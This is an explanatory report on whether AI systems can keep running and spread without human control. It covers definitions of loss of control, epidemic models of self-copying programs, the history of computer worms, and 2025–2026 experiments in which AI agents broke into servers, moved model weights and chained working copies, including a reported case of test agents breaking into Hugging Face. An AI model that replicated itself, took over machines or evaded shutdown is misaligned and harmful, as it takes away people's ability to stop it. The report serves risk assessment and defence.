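# Can AI systems keep running and spreading without human control?

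## What it means for AI to run beyond human control

Most AI systems in use today depend on people at many points. One company trains the model, another rents out the machines it runs on, somebody writes its instructions and somebody pays the bill. Researchers and regulators have begun to ask whether a system could keep working, and perhaps multiply, if those people stepped back or could no longer direct it. They usually call the bad outcome "loss of control", a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, traces this worry, which predates today's AI, back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener.

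If everyone responsible for an AI system stopped giving it instructions, what would keep it running, what would make it spread, and who could stop it?

A chat assistant does not keep running on its own, because it produces text only when a user sends a message and is otherwise idle. An AI agent, which is a model connected to tools so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal, is a harder case. For example, a travel company might use an agent to read customers' mail and rebook their flights. If the staff left, mail would still arrive and the agent would keep responding to it until a payment card expired, an airline changed its booking site or the developer retired that version of the model. That might take days or a year. But nothing in this setup would make the agent spread, and several people could each stop it within an afternoon, in different ways.

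### The parts of a running system and who can switch them off

The core of an AI system is a file containing a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer adjusts these numbers until the model gives useful output. Anyone who has the weights can then run the model if they also have compute, meaning processors and time on them. The processors use the weights to calculate output text from input text.

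The harness is ordinary software that turns the model into an agent. It sends the model a description of the situation, reads the reply, carries out whatever action the reply calls for (such as searching a mailbox or buying a ticket), saves notes to a memory file, and sends the result back for another round. The agent's task comes from standing instructions written by the operator, here the travel company, and a request from the user, here the customer.

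| Part | Who can normally withdraw it | What stays in place afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, if it keeps the file on servers it controls; otherwise whoever holds each copy | Copies in other hands |
| Harness | The operator | The model, which another harness can use |
| Instructions | The operator and the user | Actions already under way, unless the harness checks for a cancellation |
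| Compute | The cloud host, the owner of the machine, or whoever pays the bill | Saved weights and memory, which can start again elsewhere |

Sometimes one company is the developer, operator and cloud host, and its engineers control every way to stop the system except the user's. More often, different firms control these, and they have different information. The travel company can stop its harness in a minute, and the developer may never notice. The cloud host can see that a customer is using processors but may not know what for.

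Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, most affect who can shut a model down. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer shut down the copies others hold, and each holder decides whether their copy runs.

Lawmakers and regulators have started to propose rules to ensure that AI systems can be shut down. In July 2026 two members of the US Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down, as Straight Arrow reported in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa*. The Reserve Bank of India's draft guidance of June 2026 says financial firms should be able to override, suspend or deactivate the models they use, with a kill switch if necessary, according to Hindustan Times. Neither proposal would by itself cover a copy of published weights on a private machine.

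A switch is also less useful if the agent can do a lot before anyone uses it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish an agent's affordances from its permissions. Affordances are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as an internet connection. Permissions are the actions it has authority to take, such as spending 500 euros without asking. Stopping the travel agent does not cancel the tickets it has already bought. If it also had permission to open accounts with other cloud hosts, stopping the harness at the travel company might no longer stop everything it had started.

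### What counts as losing control

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) uses "loss of control" to mean that people have no reliable way to direct, constrain or stop an AI system that acts autonomously. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released it in September 2026 to announce its first thematic brief, which is backed by 40 independent experts. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

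Both definitions leave open whether people can get control back, but others do not. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) sets the EU wording beside that of the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), under which a scenario counts only if there is "no clear path to regaining control". In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues changed the test to whether regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response scheme on the distinction between extremely costly and impossible recovery. According to that paper, even if recovery is impossible, humanity could be permanently marginalised rather than extinct. People may find out whether recovery is possible only by trying, so under any such test nobody could confidently call an event a loss of control while it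 was still going on.

A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, quoted by Stix and colleagues, defines loss of control loosely. Its definition includes any scenario in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, that includes a chatbot that answers in English when asked for French. Counts of incidents depend heavily on the definition used. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that tracks reports of loss-of-control incidents, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026. Hindustan Times gives that figure alongside a broad description of loss of control as an AI system acting outside its intended rules, goals or human oversight. Almost none of those incidents can have been extremely difficult or impossible to reverse, because so many lasting failures would have visibly changed the world.

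In the best-known case of that summer, agents under test at OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Whether this was a loss of control depends on the definition. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says it was. The UN panel is slightly more guarded. In its summary of the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, it calls the case "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of one route to losing control. The case doesn't meet the definition used by Bengio and colleagues, because people stopped the agents.

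Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute rejects phrases like "rogue" and "loss of human control". In a post that Common Dreams quoted in *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she argued that they prevent people from distinguishing autonomy from a faulty reward function (the score that training pushes a model to raise) in a system working on an assigned task. She has a point about "rogue", which suggests a motive, but the UN panel's definition does not include motive. Its test is whether people could direct, constrain or stop the agents, and a badly chosen score can lead an agent to break a constraint just as a hidden goal can.

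### Kinds and degrees

The *International AI Safety Report* calls loss of control "active" when AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, whether or not somebody designed or instructed them to. It calls loss of control "passive" when people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or when nobody has an incentive to oversee them. In the passive case, the systems don't resist human control. People may still be able to shut them down but have no way of knowing when they should.

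Researchers have given the passive kind much less attention, with the main exception of those who write about "gradual disempowerment". Bengio and colleagues cover only the active kind in their 2026 chapter on loss of control and discuss part of the rest under human autonomy. Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment because they consider it too uncertain for their method. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) also exclude it in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, but they name competitive pressure and strong trust in the systems' decisions as its drivers.

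Stix and colleagues wanted to grade the outcomes. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of their study, describes how they reviewed 130 works, drew out 12 concrete scenarios and placed each on two axes. Severity is how many people an event harms and how badly; persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. Three bands came out of this:

- Deviation: some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain, and below the economic threshold that US agencies use for a national-level event.
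- Bounded loss of control: great damage or suffering, difficult to contain but possible, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control: maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the defining example.

The boundaries are approximate, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge. A bigger weakness is that they used economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence, so the two axes are less independent than the chart suggests. The scheme also has no clear category for low severity combined with high persistence. An agent that earned just enough to rent its own server, did little harm and proved impossible to track down would rate as trivial in severity but extreme in persistence. This missing case is important here because the question is whether AI can keep going without people.

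Another approach starts by defining what it means to have control. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) imagines a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it drives to the next rest stop because the passenger probably needs a toilet. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for a command and stops at the gym because a workout would be good for the passenger. With each step from explicit to delegated control, the car becomes safer in a sense, because it accounts for more of what the passenger left unsaid, but the passenger has less say. Yampolskiy considers the AI to be in control once the passenger has delegated control to it.

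Uuk and colleagues base their definition on the middle of this range. They define loss of control as a failure of implicit or aligned control (they call the latter "intention-based"), so that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. They exclude explicit control because literal obedience is unsafe and sometimes impossible; for example, no system can fully obey the order "disobey me". They also exclude delegated control, which they treat as a separate problem. They then narrow the definition further to systems that seek power without anyone having intended it.

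Within that narrow scope, they graded 19 empirical studies and found loss of control "weakly plausible", which rates the quality of the evidence, not the probability. The grade is already somewhat out of date because the studies cover systems only up to mid-2025. It also doesn't cover cases like the car that drives to the gym, or passengers who no longer mind where it takes them.

Control also differs from alignment. A system is aligned with its developers if it robustly pursues the objectives they intend. Uuk and colleagues point out that an aligned system stays controllable, but that strong enough safeguards might also let developers control an unaligned one.

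### Autonomy, diffusion and loss of control

Autonomy and diffusion often appear in the same headlines and can be confused. Autonomy is how much a system does between one human decision about it and the next. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through users, firms and machines.

Autonomy, spread and loss of control can each occur without the others, as cars illustrate. A single driverless prototype lapping a closed track has a great deal of autonomy, but an engineer can stop it remotely at any moment. Ordinary family cars have spread across the world with almost no autonomy, and they stop when the driver brakes. If one of them skids on ice, the driver is still making decisions every second, but the car does not follow them. Road-safety engineers call this loss of control. Stix and colleagues found that in the car industry the term means a yaw, or turning motion, away from the driver's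 intended path.

AI can also spread widely without running beyond human control. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026, which The National covered in *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Most of these systems wait for the next message. However, wide diffusion can lead to passive loss of control even when every machine follows instructions. Any driver can stop a car, but no government could take all cars off the road next week, because too much depends on them.

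### Three conditions for continuing without people

According to Bengio and colleagues, for active loss of control to begin would require AI systems that can undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. For a system to then keep running, three conditions must hold at the same time.

To keep running beyond human control, an AI system must meet three conditions. Something must renew or copy it, because disks fail and passwords expire. Something must supply its resources, either by paying for compute or by taking over other people's machines. And people must either fail to remove it or never try. A system that somebody maintains, funds and can switch off is an ordinary product. A system that nobody can find will still stop when its prepaid server time runs out if it has neither income nor stolen machines.

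Each condition can be met by an AI system or by people. Renewal might come from self-replication, where a system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help, or from thousands of hobbyists downloading the same weights. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for self-replication "speculative" because the two studies they assessed point in opposite directions. An agent might earn enough to cover its running costs, or a finance department might neglect to cancel its account. A system can evade removal, but people can also fail to attempt it, because each person able to shut the system down assumes that another will or because the business can no longer operate without it. Mixed cases may well be more realistic for now, such as an agent that cannot copy itself but runs on widely downloaded weights and an account whose bill nobody checks.

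## When spread sustains itself, in mathematics and in the record of computer worms

A system that copies itself lasts only if new copies appear at least as fast as people remove the old ones. Epidemiologists describe the same balance in infections with the reproduction number, R, which here means the average number of new copies that one copy produces before somebody removes it. Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine over a network, provide nearly forty years of evidence on how well this rule holds in practice. They contain no AI, and some kept spreading long after their creators had lost or given up control.

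### The threshold at one

Suppose a copy makes *a* attempts to set up another copy before someone removes it, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. It produces R = *a* × *p* new copies on average. A copy that makes 20 attempts with a 5% chance each time produces one new copy on average, just enough to replace itself.

Each copy produces an average of R new ones, so a single copy has on average R descendants in the first generation, R² in the second and Rⁿ in the *n*th. The process dies out if R is below 1 and can grow if R is above 1. With R at 0.8, 100 copies produce 80, then 64, and about 11 by the tenth generation. With R at 1.5, 100 copies produce 150, then 225, and nearly 5,800 by the tenth.

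An outbreak with R below 1 can take a while to die out. The average total number of copies, including the first, is 1/(1 − R), which is five when R is 0.8 and twenty when R is 0.95. Someone who saw only the first days of an outbreak that grew from one machine to twenty might reasonably think the spread was sustaining itself.

The number of attempts a copy makes is its attempts per hour multiplied by the hours it survives. Defenders can therefore lower R by slowing copies down, finding them sooner, or making each attempt less likely to work. How much time they have to do this also depends on how long each generation takes. If R is 2 and a generation takes an hour, a process grows about a thousandfold in ten hours. If a generation takes a month, the same growth takes ten months, which gives people much more time to change R.

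*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates in laboratory tests of 33% for one small model and 6% for a larger one on the third machine of a chain. At 33%, a copy needs slightly more than 3 attempts on average to replace itself. At 6%, it needs about 17. If each attempt took an hour, a copy of the small model would have to survive for a little over three hours, and a copy of the larger one for about 17 hours.

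These break-even figures overstate how easily the copies would spread outside the laboratory, because the test servers were easy to enter, had no defences and were directly within the model's reach. If only one in ten of the machines a copy met outside the laboratory were that weak, and it could not enter the others at all, its success rate would fall from 33% to 3.3%, and it would need 30 attempts to break even.

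### Why a process that can grow often doesn't

R is an average, so even when it is above 1, the first copy's line may die out by chance. Someone may remove the first copy before it produces a successor, or it may produce one successor that then fails. Let *q* be the probability that everything descended from a single copy eventually disappears. If the first copy has *k* successors, the probability that all *k* of their lines die out is *q* to the power *k*. Averaging *q* to the power *k* over the possible values of *k* gives an equation for *q*.

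When a copy makes many attempts and each has a small chance, the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of rare events. The equation then simplifies to

*q* = exp(R(*q* − 1)).

The value *q* = 1 always satisfies the equation. If R is 1 or less, no smaller solution exists and extinction is certain. If R is above 1, there is a second solution below 1, and that is the probability of extinction. For R = 1.5, it is about 0.42. Roughly half of that is the 22% chance that the first copy produces no successors.

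So one failed outbreak is weak evidence that R is below 1. The number of starting copies also matters. If five copies start independently with R at 1.5, the chance that all five lines die out is about 1.3%.

The 0.42 chance of extinction depends on the Poisson assumption as well as on R. If every copy made exactly three attempts, each with an even chance of success, R would still be 1.5 but the chance of extinction would drop to 0.24. If copies instead faced a constant risk of removal, so that a few lasted much longer than the rest, the same R would give a 0.67 chance of extinction. An outbreak that depends on a few long-lived copies is therefore more likely to die out early than one with the same R in which copies spread more evenly.

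### Running out of targets

Growth by a constant factor can't continue once most of the available machines already have a copy. Write *i* for the share of vulnerable machines that have one, and *K* for the number of machines that one copy takes over per hour at the start. Later on, only a fraction 1 − *i* of the machines it finds are still free, so the share grows at the rate

d*i*/d*t* = *K* *i* (1 − *i*).

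This is the logistic equation. Its solution, *i* = 1/(1 + exp(−*K*(*t* − *T*))), is an S-shaped curve that reaches one half at time *T*. The infection grows almost exponentially at first, spreads fastest at the midpoint, and slows as uninfected machines run out. It takes about 9.2/*K* hours to go from 1% of the vulnerable machines to 99%, whether there are ten thousand of them or ten million.

That equation has no term for removing the program. If people clean machines at a rate of *m* per hour, and a cleaned machine can catch the program again, the growth rate falls by *m* × *i*. R is then *K*/*m*, and the infected share levels off at 1 − 1/R instead of reaching 100%.

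The same expression gives the share of machines that defenders must protect in advance. If they protect a share *v*, chosen without regard to which machines a copy will try, R falls to R(1 − *v*), which is below 1 when *v* exceeds 1 − 1/R. With R at 3, they must protect more than two thirds. Protecting half would leave R at 1.5, so the outbreak could still grow, though more slowly.

| R | Chance that a line from one copy dies out (Poisson) | Share of targets that defenders must protect |
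|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 82% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 42% | 33% |
| 2 | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 6% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 80% |

Each of the older worms carried a fixed set of ways into a machine, so a software update that closed them protected the machine completely. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that this is not true of a worm that uses a language model to choose a different attack for each machine. They tested such a worm on an isolated network. A single update against this kind of worm would lower *p* on a machine but not bring it to zero, so defenders would need to update more machines than the table shows, or close more holes on each.

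### Where the simple model goes wrong

Real machines differ in how hard they are to break into. The weakest ones are compromised early, so the success rate drops as the spread continues, and an estimate of R based on the first few hours will probably be too high.

Once defenders notice an outbreak, they install updates, cut connections and share what they know, and R can drop from well above 1 to well below it within days. It can rise back above 1 when their attention moves elsewhere.

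The model also assumes that each copy is as good as its parent. Suppose that each copy makes six attempts, and that the success rate starts at one in three but halves with every generation because something is lost in copying. R would be 2 for the first copy, 1 for the next generation, then 0.5, then 0.25. The outbreak would seem to double at its first step but would end after about six copies on average.

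More elaborate models can include such effects, but their settings can be hard to determine from data. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, tried several epidemic models on six years of data from one worm. For some countries, quite different combinations of settings fitted the data equally well. A fit like that may be good enough to predict the shape of an outbreak, but not to identify which defence worked. Asghari and colleagues instead used a logistic curve for the rise and a constant percentage decline for the fall.

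### The Morris worm, 1988

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program onto the internet. The internet then consisted of about 60,000 computers, according to *With Microscope and Tweezers*, an analysis by a team at MIT. Spafford wrote in *The Internet Worm Incident* that the program reached thousands of machines and disrupted normal work for many days.

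Morris had tried to limit the worm. Before copying itself to a machine, it checked whether a copy was already running there. He worried that programmers would defeat the worm by making their machines falsely answer yes, so he had it copy itself anyway every seventh time it got a yes. He also designed it to disappear when a machine shut down, which he could expect to happen every week or two.

Morris badly underestimated how often machines would receive these checks. A machine that received seven between restarts would gain one surplus copy, which the restart would clear. A machine that received seventy would gain ten, each of which would send out checks of its own. The copies piled up until the computers could do little besides run them. Morris and a friend then sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

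The defenders had a similar problem when some organisations, including the US Department of Defense, unplugged their connections to keep the worm out. In Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20*, the programmer Eric Allman recalled that this also cut the main channel people were using to coordinate, which delayed the repair. Several groups, including one at MIT, took the program apart to learn how it worked. The MIT team wrote in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that the people involved had acted swiftly and effectively.

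Restarting a machine removed every copy of the worm on it, so a site could get rid of the worm by closing the security holes and restarting its computers. Morris had lost control of his program within hours, but it could not survive a few days of determined cleaning.

### Code Red, 2001

Code Red attacked web servers that ran Microsoft's software. A programming error limited the spread of its first version, which appeared on 13 July 2001. Each copy used a random number generator to choose addresses to attack, but every copy started the generator from the same point. New copies therefore worked through the same sequence of addresses, most of which earlier copies had already tried, and the number of infected machines grew linearly instead of exponentially. Because the copies didn't search independently, *K* doesn't have the meaning here that it has in the logistic equation.

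A corrected version began to spread on 19 July. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted the logistic curve to it, using hourly counts of the connection attempts that reached one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service. Every copy had the same fixed chance of trying that site in a given hour, so the count rose and fell with the number of copies worldwide. The best fit had *K* at 1.8, meaning that early on each infected server found about 1.8 others per hour and the number of infected servers doubled about every 23 minutes. The curve passed its midpoint at about noon, Chicago time, and had nearly flattened when the worm switched itself off at 7 p.m.

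The curve fits the data well, but that is weaker evidence for the model than it may seem. Staniford and colleagues chose the growth rate, midpoint and height to match the data, and many S-shaped curves look alike. They called the fit a reasonable first approximation. Their model also assumed that nobody patched or cleaned a server during the outbreak, which was acceptable for one day but would not have been for a month.

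Code Red stopped spreading because its author had programmed it to stop at midnight UTC. Servers whose clocks were wrong kept spreading the worm until 1 August, when its code allowed it to spread again everywhere. *K* was then about 0.7, from which Staniford and colleagues inferred that the number of vulnerable servers had fallen to a little under 40% of July's.

Owners had secured most of the vulnerable servers in under two weeks, but the worm still came back. A handful of machines with bad clocks was enough to restart it because R was far above 1. At 0.7 new machines per hour, a server that stayed infected for a day could infect about 17 others in the early phase. If copies survived for a day, owners would have had to fix nearly 98% of the servers that were open in July to prevent the August outbreak by patching alone. To prevent it by cleaning alone, they would have had to remove copies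 within about 86 minutes on average.

Code Red II, an unrelated worm that used the same security hole, then held the original back for a time by competing for the same servers. Code Red II stopped on 1 October, as its author had designed it to. The original kept returning every month, and by the time Staniford and colleagues published, each return had been stronger than the last, for reasons they could not explain.

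### Conficker, from 2008

Conficker appeared in November 2008, a few weeks after Microsoft released the update that would have blocked it. In January, about a third of Windows machines still lacked the update. The worm also switched off Windows updates and common antivirus products on the machines it infected, which in the model's terms lengthened the life of each copy.

Its author meant to control the infected machines remotely. Every day, each machine used a formula to generate 250 internet addresses and tried to contact them for new instructions. The author needed to register only one of these addresses, so to cut him off, defenders had to register or block all of them every day.

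A volunteer coalition that became the Conficker Working Group set out to do this. It included Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that administer internet addresses. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that despite the blocking, the worm's author updated nearly a million machines to a new version, which would generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April 2009. The group had less than three weeks to arrange blocking with more than 100 countries, and it largely succeeded.

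The group's members considered cutting the author off from the infected machines their greatest success, and failing to clean those machines their greatest failure. Conficker didn't need instructions to spread. In the records that Asghari and colleagues analysed, infections kept rising after the group had taken over the addresses, and peaked around the end of 2010. The peak did not coincide with any arrest or update. Most likely, the worm had run out of vulnerable machines, as the logistic curve suggests.

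After its peak, the worm declined slowly. The number of infected machines fell by 37% a year in the median country and by about 23% in the slowest countries. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after defenders had cut the worm off, although its creators had long since abandoned it. At the median rate, the number of infected machines would take about 15 years to fall from a million to a thousand.

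The number of infected machines is less certain than the rate of decline. Dark Reading (2012) reported about 6.5 million infected machines when the group shut down the control system and 1.7 million at the end of 2011, which is hard to reconcile with a peak in late 2010. Asghari and colleagues had to estimate the number of machines from internet addresses. Home connections in Germany typically get a new address every day, while Dutch ones may keep theirs for months, so a simple weekly count of addresses would greatly overstate infections in Germany. The researchers used hourly counts to reduce this error.

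Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean infected computers. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker declined faster in those countries than elsewhere. They suggest that internet providers may have seen little reason to pay for removing a worm that no one controlled any more. Removing it was still worthwhile, because a machine open to Conficker was also open to other attacks. About 15% of the addresses in the logs of GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in Conficker's logs.

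Of these cases, Conficker comes closest to a program that keeps running after everyone responsible for it has gone. It had no income and could not adapt once its author lost access. It lasted because it ran on machines whose owners did not know about it or did not care, and those owners paid for the hardware and electricity.

### WannaCry, 2017

On 12 May 2017, WannaCry began encrypting files on computers around the world and demanding payment to unlock them. British hospitals were among its victims. It got in through a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier.

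Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher known as MalwareTech, unknowingly stopped it that afternoon. In *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), he explained that he had noticed the program contacting an unregistered internet address. He registered the address so that infected machines would connect to his server and he could count them, as he had done with several thousand such addresses over the previous year.

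The program first tried to connect to that address. It quit if the connection succeeded, and otherwise went on to encrypt and spread. A colleague initially told Hutchins that registering the address had caused the encryption. Hutchins checked by running the program with the address reachable, and nothing happened. When he blocked the address and ran the program again, it encrypted his test machine.

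Hutchins doubted that the authors had intended an off switch. Some systems for studying malware answer every connection request, including those to addresses that don't exist. A program that gets an answer from an unregistered address is probably running in one of them, and it can hide what it does by quitting. On this account, the authors had written the check to detect such systems. Once Hutchins registered the address, the worm got an answer on every connected machine and quit there too.

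In the model's terms, the switch cut the number of attempts to roughly zero for any new copy that could reach the address, without changing the success rate *p*. *WannaCry* (2017), by Kryptos Logic, the company Hutchins worked for, estimates that the worm disrupted a few hundred thousand systems before the switch and reached 2 to 3 million more in the following two weeks without harming them. The company had an interest in reporting a large number, and its estimate depends on a guess about how often people restart their computers. It directly observed about 727,000 distinct internet addresses contacting its server.

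People also had to keep the switch working. Attackers repeatedly flooded the server with traffic, and if they had knocked it offline, the worm would have started up again. Some firewall operators and internet providers may have blocked the address because they associated it with malware, which would have put the machines on their networks back at risk. Hutchins had warned on the first weekend that anyone could remove the check and release the worm again.

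Somebody removed the switch within two days. Mackenzie tracked the altered copies in *WannaCry Aftershock*, a study for the security company Sophos. In the last three months of 2018, Sophos's software blocked about 5.1 million attempts by WannaCry to infect its customers' machines. The original file accounted for 40 of them. Mackenzie's team obtained 2,725 of the altered versions, which made up nearly 98% of the detections. Every one bypassed the switch, but the part that encrypts files was broken in all of them.

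The original version also survived. Eighteen months after the outbreak, more than 630,000 internet addresses contacted the switch in one week, according to TechSpot's *WannaCry still lies dormant on thousands of computers*. This is compatible with Sophos's finding, because Sophos counted attacks, and an original copy that reaches the switch quits before it attacks anybody. IT Pro's *WannaCry's ghost is still wreaking havoc five years on* described the worm as still very much active, in versions without the switch.

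The harmless versions can become more common without anyone planning it. When a copy encrypts files, the owner notices and cleans or replaces the machine. A copy that only spreads gives the owner no reason to look, so it stays longer and makes more attempts to spread. It also gives the machine some protection, because the original WannaCry skips computers that already have a copy. Mackenzie warned against relying on this protection, since a machine that can catch the broken version has probably gone without security updates for years.

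## AI models that copy themselves to other machines

Code Red and WannaCry were small programs that could run on whatever machine they entered. An AI model is much harder to move and run. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has weights of about 119 gigabytes, and Air and colleagues needed two data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) to run it. Ordinary office computers and home routers don't have such processors.

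To replicate, an AI system has to get through five stages:

1. It finds a machine it could use.
2. It gains access to that machine by breaking in, renting it or using access it already has.
3. It moves the weights there, along with the harness and its instructions.
4. It installs the software that runs the model and gets the copy to respond.
5. The copy repeats the process on another machine.

A system must get through all five stages, so the chances multiply. If it gets through each stage 80% of the time, it completes the sequence 33% of the time. If researchers complete the first two stages for it, that rises to 51%. Much of the disagreement about these experiments is about which stages the researchers made easy.

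The stages concern capability, meaning whether a system can copy itself if it tries. Most of the experiments did not test propensity, which is whether a system would try without being told to, because the researchers told the model to make a copy.

### Stages tested separately in 2025

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai drew wide attention with an early claim that AI models could copy themselves. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, they ran ten trials each on a model from Meta and a model from Alibaba. The Meta model produced a separate working copy of itself in 50% of trials, and the Alibaba model did so in 90%. When files were missing or software conflicted, the models worked around the problem, for example by stopping the conflicting program or rebooting the system. Ten trials is very few, and five successes in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere between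 about 24% and 76%.

In a related 2025 experiment by Pan and colleagues, a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) copied itself to another machine in 70% of trials. Air and colleagues point out that the model already had direct access to that machine. The experiment therefore tested whether the model could move its weights and start the copy, tasks that a competent system administrator does routinely.

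Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues covered more of the process in RepliBench (2025), but tested its parts separately. They wrote 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of storage, copying them onto other machines, and staying on those machines for long periods. They concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication, although they passed many of the parts and were improving rapidly.

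In tests it published, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models did well at obtaining compute, including tasks such as navigating a cloud provider's website, but struggled to copy themselves onto the machines and keep their access. AISI cautioned that a model that passed all the individual tests might still fail to complete the full process.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but the score measured how often a model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on only 7% of them has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. That may be good enough for an agent that can fail and retry without being detected, but not for one that would be exposed by its first mistake.

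### From a break-in to a working copy

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, reported an experiment that tested the whole process. Air and colleagues put an agent on one server and a deliberately vulnerable web application on another. In a single prompt, they told the agent to break into the second server, copy a model and its harness there, and start the copy. They counted a run as successful if the copy answered a request.

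The open-weight models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models could not, because their weights are on Anthropic's and OpenAI's servers, so they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. Some runs ended when the model refused the task. Air and colleagues exclude these runs from their main results, in the third column of the table. The last column includes them as failures.

| Model | Released | Working copy, refusals left out | Working copy, all runs |
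|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | | 33% | 27% |

The jump from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is too large to be chance, even with only 36 runs each. The difference between the last two Qwen models could be chance, so the table doesn't show that the smaller one is better at this.

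Claude's improvement at copying itself over nine months came almost entirely from getting better at transferring a very large file and installing unfamiliar software. Opus 4 already took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it moved the weights across in only 8 and had a working copy in 2. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 runs, moved the weights in all 35 and got a working copy in 29.

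The targets were so easy that even the oldest Claude model always got in, so the rise to 81% doesn't show how well models would do against better-defended machines. The models improved at installing and repairing software, and developers have good reason to keep improving that skill because customers want it. Developers could hardly train a model not to install programs, though they could train it to refuse to break into computers.

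Qwen3.5-122B-A10B failed most often at a different point. The agent that broke in was supposed to start a second agent to do the copying, so that neither would run out of memory. The first agent took control of the target in 30 of 47 runs, but the second agent found the files it was meant to copy in only 12. Air and colleagues attribute failures after this handover mostly to overfull memory and transfers that timed out. They had not tuned the harness for any of the models, so a better harness might raise the success rates without any change in the model.

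The 81% success rate also applies only to the first copy. No Claude model has copied itself in these tests. Opus 4.6 instead leaves a Qwen model on the new machine, and that model would have to make any further copies at Qwen's much lower success rate.

In some runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent worked out that the weights were on Hugging Face and downloaded them from there instead of sending them from the first server. Nobody had suggested this. It avoids a slow transfer, but the copy then depends on a website whose owner can watch for unusual downloads or block them.

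### Copies that make further copies

Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make another. They saved the state of a machine on which Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had installed itself, started the copy from there and gave it a new target. The success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third.

Each copy has exactly the same weights as its parent, so copying does not degrade the model. The later copies took control of their targets more often, in 94% and 96% of runs, compared with 64% for the first. The losses came during transfer and installation. The targets also differed from one step to the next, and the gap between 9% and 6% could be due to chance.

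The researchers restarted each step from a success, so the chance of an unbroken chain is the product of the three rates. If each copy had one attempt, three successes in a row would happen about once in a thousand tries. If every step succeeded at the 33% rate that Qwen3.6-27B reached against its first target, it would happen about once in 27 tries.

That smaller model did complete such a chain. Air and colleagues rented four machines from three cloud companies, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started the model once on the first machine. The model broke into the second machine, installed a copy of itself and passed on its instructions. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, with no human involvement after the first prompt. The researchers then stopped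 the experiment while the last copy was still working. The experiment shows that such a chain is possible, but one completed chain is not enough to estimate a success rate.

Guan and colleagues, a group led from the University of Toronto, published a longer test in June. They built an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, and added weaknesses that are common in company networks. They ran their worm 15 times, for seven days each time. On average, it gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. The longest chain of copies in each run averaged 5.1 generations, and the maximum across all runs was seven.

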